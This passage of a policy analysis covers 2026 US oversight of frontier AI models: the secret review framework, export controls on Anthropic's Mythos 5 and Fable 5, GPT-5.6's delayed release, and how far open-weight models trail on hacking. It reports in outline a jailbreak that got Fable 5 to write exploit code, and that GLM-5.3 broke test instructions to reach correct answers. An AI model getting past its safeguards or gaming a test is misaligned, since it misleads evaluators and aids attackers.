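Officials may not regard the exemption as permanent. At the meeting on 4 August, they told industry representatives that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, according to anonymous sources cited in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026). *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (Xinhua, 2026), a Chinese news agency report that draws partly on the Wall Street Journal, also cites sources who think exempt models might face review later if their abilities improve sharply.

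Extending the review to open models would not need a new executive order. The order defines a covered frontier model only by its cyber abilities, and officials limited the definition to closed models when they wrote the framework. The reported statement protecting open models covers only those already released, so the government could ask to see the next one before publication without contradicting it.

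A leap in ability would be a poor trigger for review, though, because someone has to measure it first. If the government first tests a model after publication, the review comes too late for that model. For an extension to work, the government would have to request models that might cross the threshold, perhaps judging by the computing power used to train them or the developer's own tests. The extension would also need rules for cases that the present division does not cover, such as a model that a company first offers through an API and plans to publish as weights a month later.

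No official had announced such an extension by early December 2026, but the text is secret, so the administration could have amended it without outsiders knowing.

### Pressure to publish the framework

The order classifies the benchmark but requires neither secrecy nor publication for the rest of the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* cites three anonymous sources who said that only the participating companies would receive the details. Defenders of this decision told Mitchell that national security was at stake and that the document was still changing. Neither argument justifies keeping the whole framework secret. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw none "to hide how the program works".

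On 9 September a coalition of 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the White House AI framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology, and the signatories ranged from Public Citizen, on the left, to Americans for Prosperity, on the right. They accepted that the government might withhold some portions, but asked for the standards, requirements, structure and operating details. They also argued that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies' models and harm smaller and open-source developers. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that the administration had generally kept such developers out of its discussions.

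The complaint is that smaller developers cannot read the rules, so they cannot tell whether their next model is covered, what security the government expects or how long to allow before a launch. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can read them, and also helped edit the draft. An open-weight developer may not know exactly where the exemption ends.

Secrecy also makes it hard to judge who shaped the exemption. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, an advocate of open models, met Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the week before the August meeting. No public evidence shows that Huang asked for the exemption or that it resulted from those talks. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that two Democratic senators asked the administration in October about industry influence on the framework. In a letter announced on 4 August, five Democratic senators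 had questioned the standards for judging a model's risk and called on Congress to put a public framework into law (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*).

The White House has not given way, either to these requests or to the Protect Democracy lawsuit.

### The September accord and the auditor deadline

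In late September, Trump signed a separate voluntary accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump has called the accord "morally binding".

The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on some with the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. By 31 December 2026 each company is to hire an outside auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Hashim and colleagues reported the auditor deadline on 4 December. Stan (2026) points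 out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. A company could therefore meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract.

The accord's commitments apply to companies, whereas the August framework applies to closed models. Nvidia has therefore agreed to hire an auditor even though its open models are exempt from government review. The auditor might examine those models before publication, but the commitments do not require it. A private auditor would also have no access to the NSA's classified benchmark unless the government granted it. None of the Chinese developers signed the accord.

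The task force adopted its charter on 15 October. The charter gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, covering biosecurity as well as cyber threats, and discussed no new laws or rules at that meeting.

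## The Mythos and Fable restrictions and the delayed release of GPT-5.6

Before the summer of 2026, no government test had publicly delayed an AI model's release. In June the US government forced two Anthropic models off the market three days after their launch, then persuaded OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6's public release by about two weeks. Officials had not finished the framework that the executive order called for, so they used export-control law against Anthropic and made a request to OpenAI.

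### From the Mythos announcement to the controls

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but released it only to selected partners because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. That announcement began the process that led to the executive order of 2 June, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

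On 9 June Anthropic released two new models built on the same underlying system. Mythos 5 went to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive security programme. Fable 5 went to the public with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. According to Anthropic figures cited in iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*, Mythos 5 captured 10.75 "capability flags" in Chrome's JavaScript engine on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, compared with 4.44 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

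The US government, UK AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had also approved the release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter, as quoted by Bloomberg (2026), required the company to have a licence to export or transfer either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" wherever located. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter also threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time,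 so it switched off both models for everyone.

Officials gave several reasons for the restrictions. The letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, but Bloomberg noted that the letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an administration official said that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos and that Anthropic had refused a request to pause the release. The official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its defences, perhaps within weeks. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that officials also thought some of Anthropic's partners were too closely linked to China.

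Anthropic gave its own account of the jailbreak in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5, the public model, to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write exploit code for one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese open-weight Kimi series, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

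Anthropic wanted its models back, but outsiders could repeat these tests on the public models. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts backed the company in an open letter on 14 June. Even so, the officials' concern may have been reasonable. The Amazon method had unlocked only abilities that weaker models also had, but the system behind Fable's classifiers could do much more, and officials who had just learned of one gap could not rule out others. Anthropic replied that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

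The fear that a partner might pass on access explains the restriction on Mythos 5 better than the jailbreak does. The jailbreak is a poor explanation because Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards by design and went only to chosen partners.

### How the controls ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5 but did not mention Fable 5. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

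Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and the public could use Fable again the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick warned that Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke these commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic's cooperation on later models was therefore no longer entirely voluntary.

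The company also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, though harmless coding requests are now blocked more often than before. Anthropic reports that government researchers at CAISI tested the new safeguards and the old ones, whose weakness had set off the shutdown, and judged both extraordinarily strong.

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI began showing GPT-5.6 to the government about a month before its planned launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model at the White House in early June. The company thought it might have to release the model in stages but did not expect severe restrictions, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, then asked OpenAI to release the model first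 to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

About 20 companies received the model on 26 June. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) states only that the company had told the government about the partners' participation. Altman reportedly described a larger role for the government, telling staff that it would be "approving access customer by customer"; *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) attributes the remark to The Information. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) also reported that customers first needed government clearance.

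OpenAI objected in the post that announced the preview, saying it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default" because the process kept the best tools from users, businesses, foreign partners and the people who defend computer networks. It also reported that GPT-5.6 was below the "critical" level on the company's own scale of cyber danger. The model had found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but had not built a complete working attack on its own.

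CAISI tested the model further while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. A source told Axios on Tuesday 7 July that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", and late that night the company announced a public launch for Thursday 9 July. A White House official rejected the phrase in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), published on 8 July, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that timing decisions belonged entirely to the companies.

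Altman wrote on 26 June that OpenAI had planned an open launch for that day, so the request delayed public access by 13 days. Previews for the government had begun a month earlier, so it first saw the model about six weeks before the public launch.

| Model | Start of the restriction | End of the restriction | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 12 June: Anthropic disables it | 1 July: public access returns | 19 days |
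| Mythos 5 | 12 June: Anthropic disables it | 26 June: Commerce allows access for over 100 US institutions | 14 days, longer for other partners |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June: original date for public launch | 9 July: new date for public launch | 13 days |

These delays are weak evidence of how long later reviews took. OpenAI chose to slow its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, and added safety tests after finding that the model might reach the critical level. It released Astra to a limited set of organisations in September and promised other paying customers access within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

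### The legal basis for the controls

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for certain exports. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop chip companies from supplying particular Chinese customers, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains. Commerce can issue them quickly because they need less consultation than a licence. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, confirmed at a House hearing in July that the letter to Anthropic had gone through no interagency review and that the law required none, according to S&P Global (2026).

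The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

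Mayer Brown finds that the models' reported capabilities give the claim of risk some factual basis. But the regulation concerns particular countries, while the letter covered every foreign person. A bigger difficulty is that Anthropic may not have been exporting anything. Its customers send requests to a model that stays on servers the company controls or rents. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the export-control bureau advised that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought Commerce lacked that power.

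No court decided whether the government had exceeded its powers under export-control law. Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with developers in Canada, sued in June, arguing that the government had (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) summarises the complaint). The company dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it.

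On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the 2018 Act's process for identifying an emerging technology, which includes public notice. They also asked whether officials had given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem before sending the company the letter.

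### Licensing in practice

Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress analysis, argues that the administration had created "the functional equivalent of a licensing regime". He thinks several steps combined to create it. Commerce showed with Anthropic that it could take a model off the market, and two weeks later OpenAI accepted a request it disliked. Officials then influenced who received GPT-5.6 early, and the public launch followed their reported approval. Semafor had similarly described the letter of 26 June as the beginning of a new regulatory regime.

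The best evidence for this view came from Kessler, the head of the export-control bureau. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next AI company come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict the spread of a model whose developer skipped the executive order's process, and that companies were now aware of this. He had publicly linked the bureau's powers to the voluntary review, whereas critics usually have to infer such a threat from how companies behave.

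The order's disclaimer of licensing, which the administration cites in reply, covers only the order's own review provisions. It does not stop Commerce from using another law. Lutnick used one, and the letter to Anthropic required a licence.

The danger may also have been real. Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. A real danger would justify restricting the model, but it would not make the system voluntary, because licensing systems also deal with such dangers. Conner's main objection is that the rules are secret, so outsiders cannot tell a security decision from a political one. A president could hold back one company's model and let a competitor's through, or give early access to one party's national committee and not the other's.

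This suspicion was stronger because Anthropic and the administration were already in conflict. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. These facts do not prove that the export controls were retaliation, but published criteria would have made the charge easier to test.

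OpenAI still had a formal choice, since no law prevented it from launching GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. But The Information reported that Altman told staff agreeing was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible. OpenAI evidently expected that refusing would delay the release longer, and it had just seen the Commerce Department act against a competitor. Fear of export controls was not necessarily its only reason, since it may also have wanted goodwill or more time to test its safeguards. Anthropic had the same formal choice until 12 June, when the government took it away by letter.

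Companies had less protection in one respect than under an ordinary licensing system. If Reuters' source is right, the government approved Fable 5, then restricted it within three days of its release. A licence would normally say what the holder may do and when the regulator may revoke it. Anthropic had only informal approval, so it had no such terms to appeal to.

Several of those involved wanted Congress to write rules. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Conner proposes a temporary power to restrict models, including open-weight ones, with mandatory disclosure, court review and a possible override by Congress. But Kessler told the House committee that more regulation does not necessarily mean more national security.

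### The limits of pressure without a statute

A president cannot create a binding licensing system by order alone. Just Security's essay *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) predicted that courts would quickly block such a system if it had no plausible basis in a statute. It also argued that the administration might not need one, because it prefers to govern through "chokepoints", places where it can control access to something others need. Days later, Commerce used a chokepoint when it imposed export controls, relying on an old export law whose reach over hosted models was doubtful.

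Officials may ask a company to delay a product, and the company may agree, but the Constitution limits officials' use of threats when speech is involved. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court considered a claim that a New York regulator had pressed insurers to stop doing business with the NRA. The Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies to punish or suppress speech.

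An AI company using this argument would first have to show that releasing a model counts as speech, which is far from settled for a hosted service. It would then need evidence of a threat. OpenAI had little evidence in June beyond Anthropic's example, but a company that received a similar request after July could quote Kessler. The government would answer that it was concerned about hacking, not about what the model might say. A secret demand to change a model's political answers, which Conner fears, would be much harder for the government to defend.

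A free-speech claim might be stronger for published weights, because publishing them looks more like publishing a document. In the closest precedent, the company Defense Distributed challenged federal export controls on computer files for 3-D printing guns on constitutional grounds. In 2021 the government told the court that the claims were moot because the State Department no longer regulated those exports, according to *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, 2023). Legion's case also ended after the government lifted its restriction. A government can often avoid a ruling on whether a control was lawful by withdrawing it before judgment.

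### What the letter could have done to downloaded weights

The letter worked within hours because Anthropic could switch its models off. The company also had much to lose by disobeying. Its staff were subject to American law, and it had confidentially filed to go public. OpenAI had a contract to supply the Defense Department's classified systems. Both companies also needed the government's goodwill for their next models.

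If Anthropic had instead posted Fable 5's weights for download on 9 June, it could have deleted the file from its own site after receiving the letter, and Commerce could have sent similar letters to American hosting companies. But anyone who had downloaded the file in those three days would still have a working model. An is-informed letter applies to the company that receives it, so Commerce would have had to find the other holders one by one or issue a general rule. It would have had little chance of enforcing letters or a rule against people in China or Russia, the countries named as the reason for the controls.

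The repair would also have failed if the weights had been published, because Anthropic fixed the reported weakness with a classifier, which someone with a private copy could leave out. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so a person who removed the safeguards trained into Fable would have had something close to Mythos. The government would have had to act before publication to keep those abilities from foreign intelligence services.

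The House members asked Lutnick whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same capability as the restricted ones. Anthropic's tests suggest that they did for the tasks in the Amazon report. An attacker could have used Kimi K2.7 for those tasks throughout the 19 days when Fable was unavailable, so the shutdown did not keep attackers from doing them. It may have prevented attacks that required a model as capable as Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws.

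Foreign developers could also keep working while American companies waited. Kate Koren, a former Commerce Department official now at the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Reuters that the longer American companies lacked a settled way to release new models widely, the more likely China was to catch up. A two-week delay may not matter much, but in June neither company could know that the wait would be so short.

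An American developer of open-weight models could still feel some of this pressure before publication, especially if it had federal contracts or other products to protect.

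## How far open-weight models trail, and what a 30-day review can achieve

A pause of two or three weeks, like those of June 2026, achieves more when the closest open-weight model is seven months behind than when it is two months behind. Several groups have measured this lag, mostly for hacking ability, and their estimates range from about two months to ten.

### UK AISI's study of July 2026

The most detailed public estimate of how far open-weight models trail in hacking is UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The institute tested two open-weight models that seemed likely to be the strongest, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and looked for earlier closed models that had performed about as well. The lag is the time between the closed model's release and the open model's.

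One part of the study used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what a program does without its source code. The easiest would suit a data analyst who knows little about security, while the hardest eight usually require a specialist with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models from four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The institute's internal tests had shown lags of six to ten months for open-weight models from January to September 2025.

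The other part used simulated company networks. In the main one, "The Last Ones", a model starts with initial access and must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in April. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 through step 11 and then stalled. Overall, it got only about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading model at hacking even when Anthropic released it seven months earlier.

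UK AISI's overall estimate of four to seven months combines these two results. The institute considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks to test models on. When a run stalls, it is also unclear whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. If planning was the problem, better software around the same model might fix it, and the real lag would be shorter than it looks.

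The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Repeated runs make up for some unreliability, but they don't help with a step the model can never do.

### Later measurements

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. In the meantime, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the model together and published their results on 23 July as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Intentionally or not, Moonshot gave both governments a short window for review by launching the model before releasing its weights.

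In the exercise The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished the exercise once in ten attempts. It was further behind at writing exploits. On 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets attackers run code of their choosing. The leading models achieved it on an average of 20.

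Z.ai announced a stronger model on 14 August. *GLM-5.3*, the company's description of the model, reports more than double GLM-5.2's results on exploit tests. Z.ai kept the same base model and changed only the later stages of training, and it acknowledges that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". CAISI published its own assessment on 17 September, so it evidently still reported on Chinese models after the administration reportedly told it in June to stop publishing on leading ones.

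In December, UK AISI published *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which is based on tests in three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, 148 days after Anthropic released Mythos 5 to its partners. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network.

The table below sets these results beside others for hacking and for general ability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers both, as does the work of the research group Epoch AI, whose hacking estimate comes from Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The most recent general figures are from the AI researcher Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

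| Source and date | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Leading models since January, on average | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
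| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo | 175 days |
| UK AISI, December 2026 | Long network attacks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

Amazon Ergo was the best American open-weight model when its weights came out on 1 December, but it was about three months behind the best Chinese one. If officials extended the American review to domestic open models, they would be reviewing models weaker than some Chinese models that people could already download.

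### How tests can misstate the lag

The measured gap between open and closed models can vary by months depending on the tests used. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about two months behind the frontier. CAISI put it eight months behind, using tests it had fixed in advance, some of them unpublished. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, found a similar pattern across the field. It measured the time between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open model doing so. The lag was four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers may be training on material that resembles the public tests, or failing to remove the tests themselves from their training data.

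Combining many tests into one number creates another difficulty. CAISI uses a method from school exam scoring that gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The model's chance of success is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, so a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. This puts models that took somewhat different tests on one scale, but it assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. That assumption fits Kimi K3 poorly, because the model could occasionally complete a whole network attack but could not fully exploit any of the browser flaws. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag also depends on the measure. It was 64 days on the general index that Raschka used, but about five months on UK AISI's networks.

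Other errors make open models look further behind than they are. UK AISI did not tune its setup to get the most out of them, though a determined attacker would. Evaluators who use outside hosting companies to keep their tests private may also get a slightly degraded version of an open model. Results also depend on how much computation a model is allowed. GPT-5.3 Codex managed tasks that take a person 3.1 hours when it had two million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), and tasks that take 10.5 hours when it had ten million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

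Evaluators also usually switch off the closed models' outer safeguards, so the measured lag ignores the advantage that an open model's weaker safeguards give an attacker. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions but never refused to build exploits when asked to do so step by step. High scores can also mislead. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reported that the security firm Irregular caught the model breaking test instructions to reach correct answers. This is a reason to distrust the score, but it offers defenders little reassurance because rule-breaking wouldn't deter criminals from using the model.

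All these lags show how old the closed models are that today's open models match, but defenders would rather know when open models will match today's closed ones. UK AISI warned in July that its result did not predict whether open developers could repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. In June, Andrew Strait, a senior official at the institute, had estimated that open models were five to seven months behind (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). Kimi K3.1 Pro then caught up with Mythos 5 in about five months, so his rough estimate held despite the jump. That gives some basis for planning, though a single success is limited evidence.

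*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) made its argument in late June, when the best open-weight model was stalling at step 11 of an exercise that Mythos Preview sometimes finished. Restricting Mythos could therefore still deny attackers some capability. By November, Uren's argument was much stronger, at least for models at the level of Mythos 5.

### Biology

No comparable public measurement exists for biological danger, and UK AISI cautions against applying its hacking result to other abilities. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions. The model answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models did, but it answered fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI was measuring willingness to answer and did not check whether the answers were correct.

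General science tests are a poor substitute. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 both scored 91% on a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. These scores are so close to the maximum that the test can hardly distinguish the models, and it does not cover laboratory work.

UK AISI first saw leading models write workable protocols for difficult laboratory experiments in late 2024. Novices who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with novices who had only the internet. If open-weight models trail in biology by about a year or less, some of them passed the late-2024 level during 2025, and holding back a new closed model would not remove that help. But open-weight developers may have filtered dangerous biology out of their training data, which could make the lag in biology much longer than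 the general lag. Because the lag is so uncertain, a government would have to guess how long to hold a model for biological reasons.

### The review window and the lag

A simple calculation, which is not a forecast, illustrates what a review changes. Suppose a closed model is ready on day 0, the government alone has it for *G* days, and the developer then releases it to everyone. Suppose also that, without any review, a comparable open-weight model would appear on day *L*.

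The public lead is the time between the closed model's public release and the open model's arrival. During it, ordinary users and defenders can work with the new ability while the developer still controls access. Without review, the public lead is *L* days. With review, if open developers progress independently of the closed release, their model still arrives on day *L* and the public lead shrinks to *L* − *G* days.

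Open developers may instead depend partly on the closed model because they train on its outputs. The review then delays their release by a share *s* of its length, from 0 to 1, and the public lead becomes *L* − (1 − *s*)*G*. The table uses lags of 120 and 210 days, close to UK AISI's figures of four and seven months, and reviews of 30 days (the limit in the signed executive order) and 90 days (the limit in the draft).

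| Lag *L* | Review *G* | Public lead, no slip | Slip of half of *G* | Slip of all of *G* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 30 days | 90 days | 105 days | 120 days |
| 120 days | 90 days | 30 days | 75 days | 120 days |
| 210 days | 30 days | 180 days | 195 days | 210 days |
| 210 days | 90 days | 120 days | 165 days | 210 days |

In the "no slip" column, attackers get the unguarded open model on the same day whatever the government does. The review only affects who can use the stronger model until then. While the government has it alone, banks and software makers cannot use it to search their own code for flaws.

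Early access for trusted partners recovers some of the loss, but the order places it after the government's period. With a lag of 120 days and a full 30-day review, partners would have the model for 90 days before a comparable one was available for download. Under the 90-day draft, they would have had 30. If partners received the model on day 0, alongside the government, they would have all 120. But that would mean more copies of a powerful model, or more accounts with access to it, before anyone had finished testing it, and officials were already worried in June about some of Anthropic's partners.

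A long review looks much worse when the lag is short. If a model had the 64-day lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a 30-day review would let it be public for 34 days before a comparable open model appeared. A 90-day review would still have 26 days to run at that point, and holding the model back for those days would not stop attackers from doing anything they could do with the open model.

An open-weight model might also cross a danger threshold before any closed one does. The American review window would not help then, because it covers only closed models. A partial remedy may be to test an open-weight model after its developer offers it for use but before the weights are published. Kimi K3's developer left some days between the two, and governments could test the model then without the developer agreeing to a formal review. Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 left a similar gap of two weeks, according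 to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. But CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 came out only after the weights did. Testing during such a gap can produce a warning, but the developer can still publish the weights.

The calculation measures the lag from when a model is ready, whereas published figures measure it from public release. Raschka points out that labs may reach a score privately well before they release anything. The government saw GPT-5.6 about six weeks before the public did. The true lag from readiness is therefore longer than the published one, and a 30-day review takes up a slightly smaller share of it than the table implies. Regular reviews would also shorten the measured lag even if open developers worked no faster. With a true lag of 120 days and a 30-day review, an evaluator would measure a lag of 90 days and might wrongly conclude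 that open models were catching up.

### How much distillation matters

If open developers had to wait for each closed release, the right-hand column of the table would apply and a review would not shorten the public lead. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3's weak hacking results support the charge. This is plausible because a model trained on another's answers would learn what that model readily shows, and Anthropic's filters block much of its models' hacking.

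Other evidence suggests the slip would be small. Z.ai credits GLM-5.3's gains to more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and to artificial practice environments. GLM-5.3 was able to build complete exploits on its own about five months after Mythos Preview, even though Anthropic never offered Mythos Preview to the public. This does not prove that GLM-5.3 was developed independently of Anthropic's models, because Fable 5, which shares Mythos 5's underlying model, was on public sale for part of that time. Its answers on ordinary programming could have been useful training material.

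While one company's newest model is under review, an open developer can also learn from that company's previous model and its competitors' models, which are still on sale, so it loses only what the newest would have added. The slip is therefore probably much shorter than the review, and perhaps closer to the "no slip" column for hacking, though nobody outside the open labs has the data to say how close.

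### What defenders can do with the time

The best evidence that a head start helps comes from Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview from April 2026. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had similar models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which has reason to present its restricted release as a success, but the number is large enough that the programme must have done some good.

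However, this number covers only flaws found. A flaw stays dangerous until someone confirms it, writes a repair and ships an update, and the user installs the update. A powerful model speeds up the first of these steps the most. If flaws are found faster than people can repair them, a backlog builds up.

Security fixes can even help attackers for a while, because open-source projects often publish a fix in their code before the update reaches users, and anyone can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit this "patch gap" in Firefox. The model did so for six recent releases, using roughly $1,000 of computing for each. A user who merely loaded a malicious page could have lost files, saved passwords and the cookies that keep people logged in to websites.

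Firefox is close to a best case for defenders, since one organisation controls the code and most copies update themselves. Hospital equipment and factory controllers often have to wait for a technician to update them. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, an expert named Papadatos says that hospitals cannot change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. Extra weeks with a strong model are therefore most useful to organisations that write software and can deliver a fix quickly. Those that only run the software gain little until the fix arrives.

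Events in October 2026 suggest that repairing software flaws had become the bottleneck. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of disclosures of critical flaws, including one affecting GitLab, a software development platform, and cites a report that emergency security teams were strained. Lambert takes the strain as a sign that the system is working and expects the number of newly found flaws to take a long time to level off. If so, another 30 days of searching would mostly add to the flaws awaiting repair. The government could better use the time to identify the flaws a new model finds most easily and get those repaired first, before anyone else has the model.

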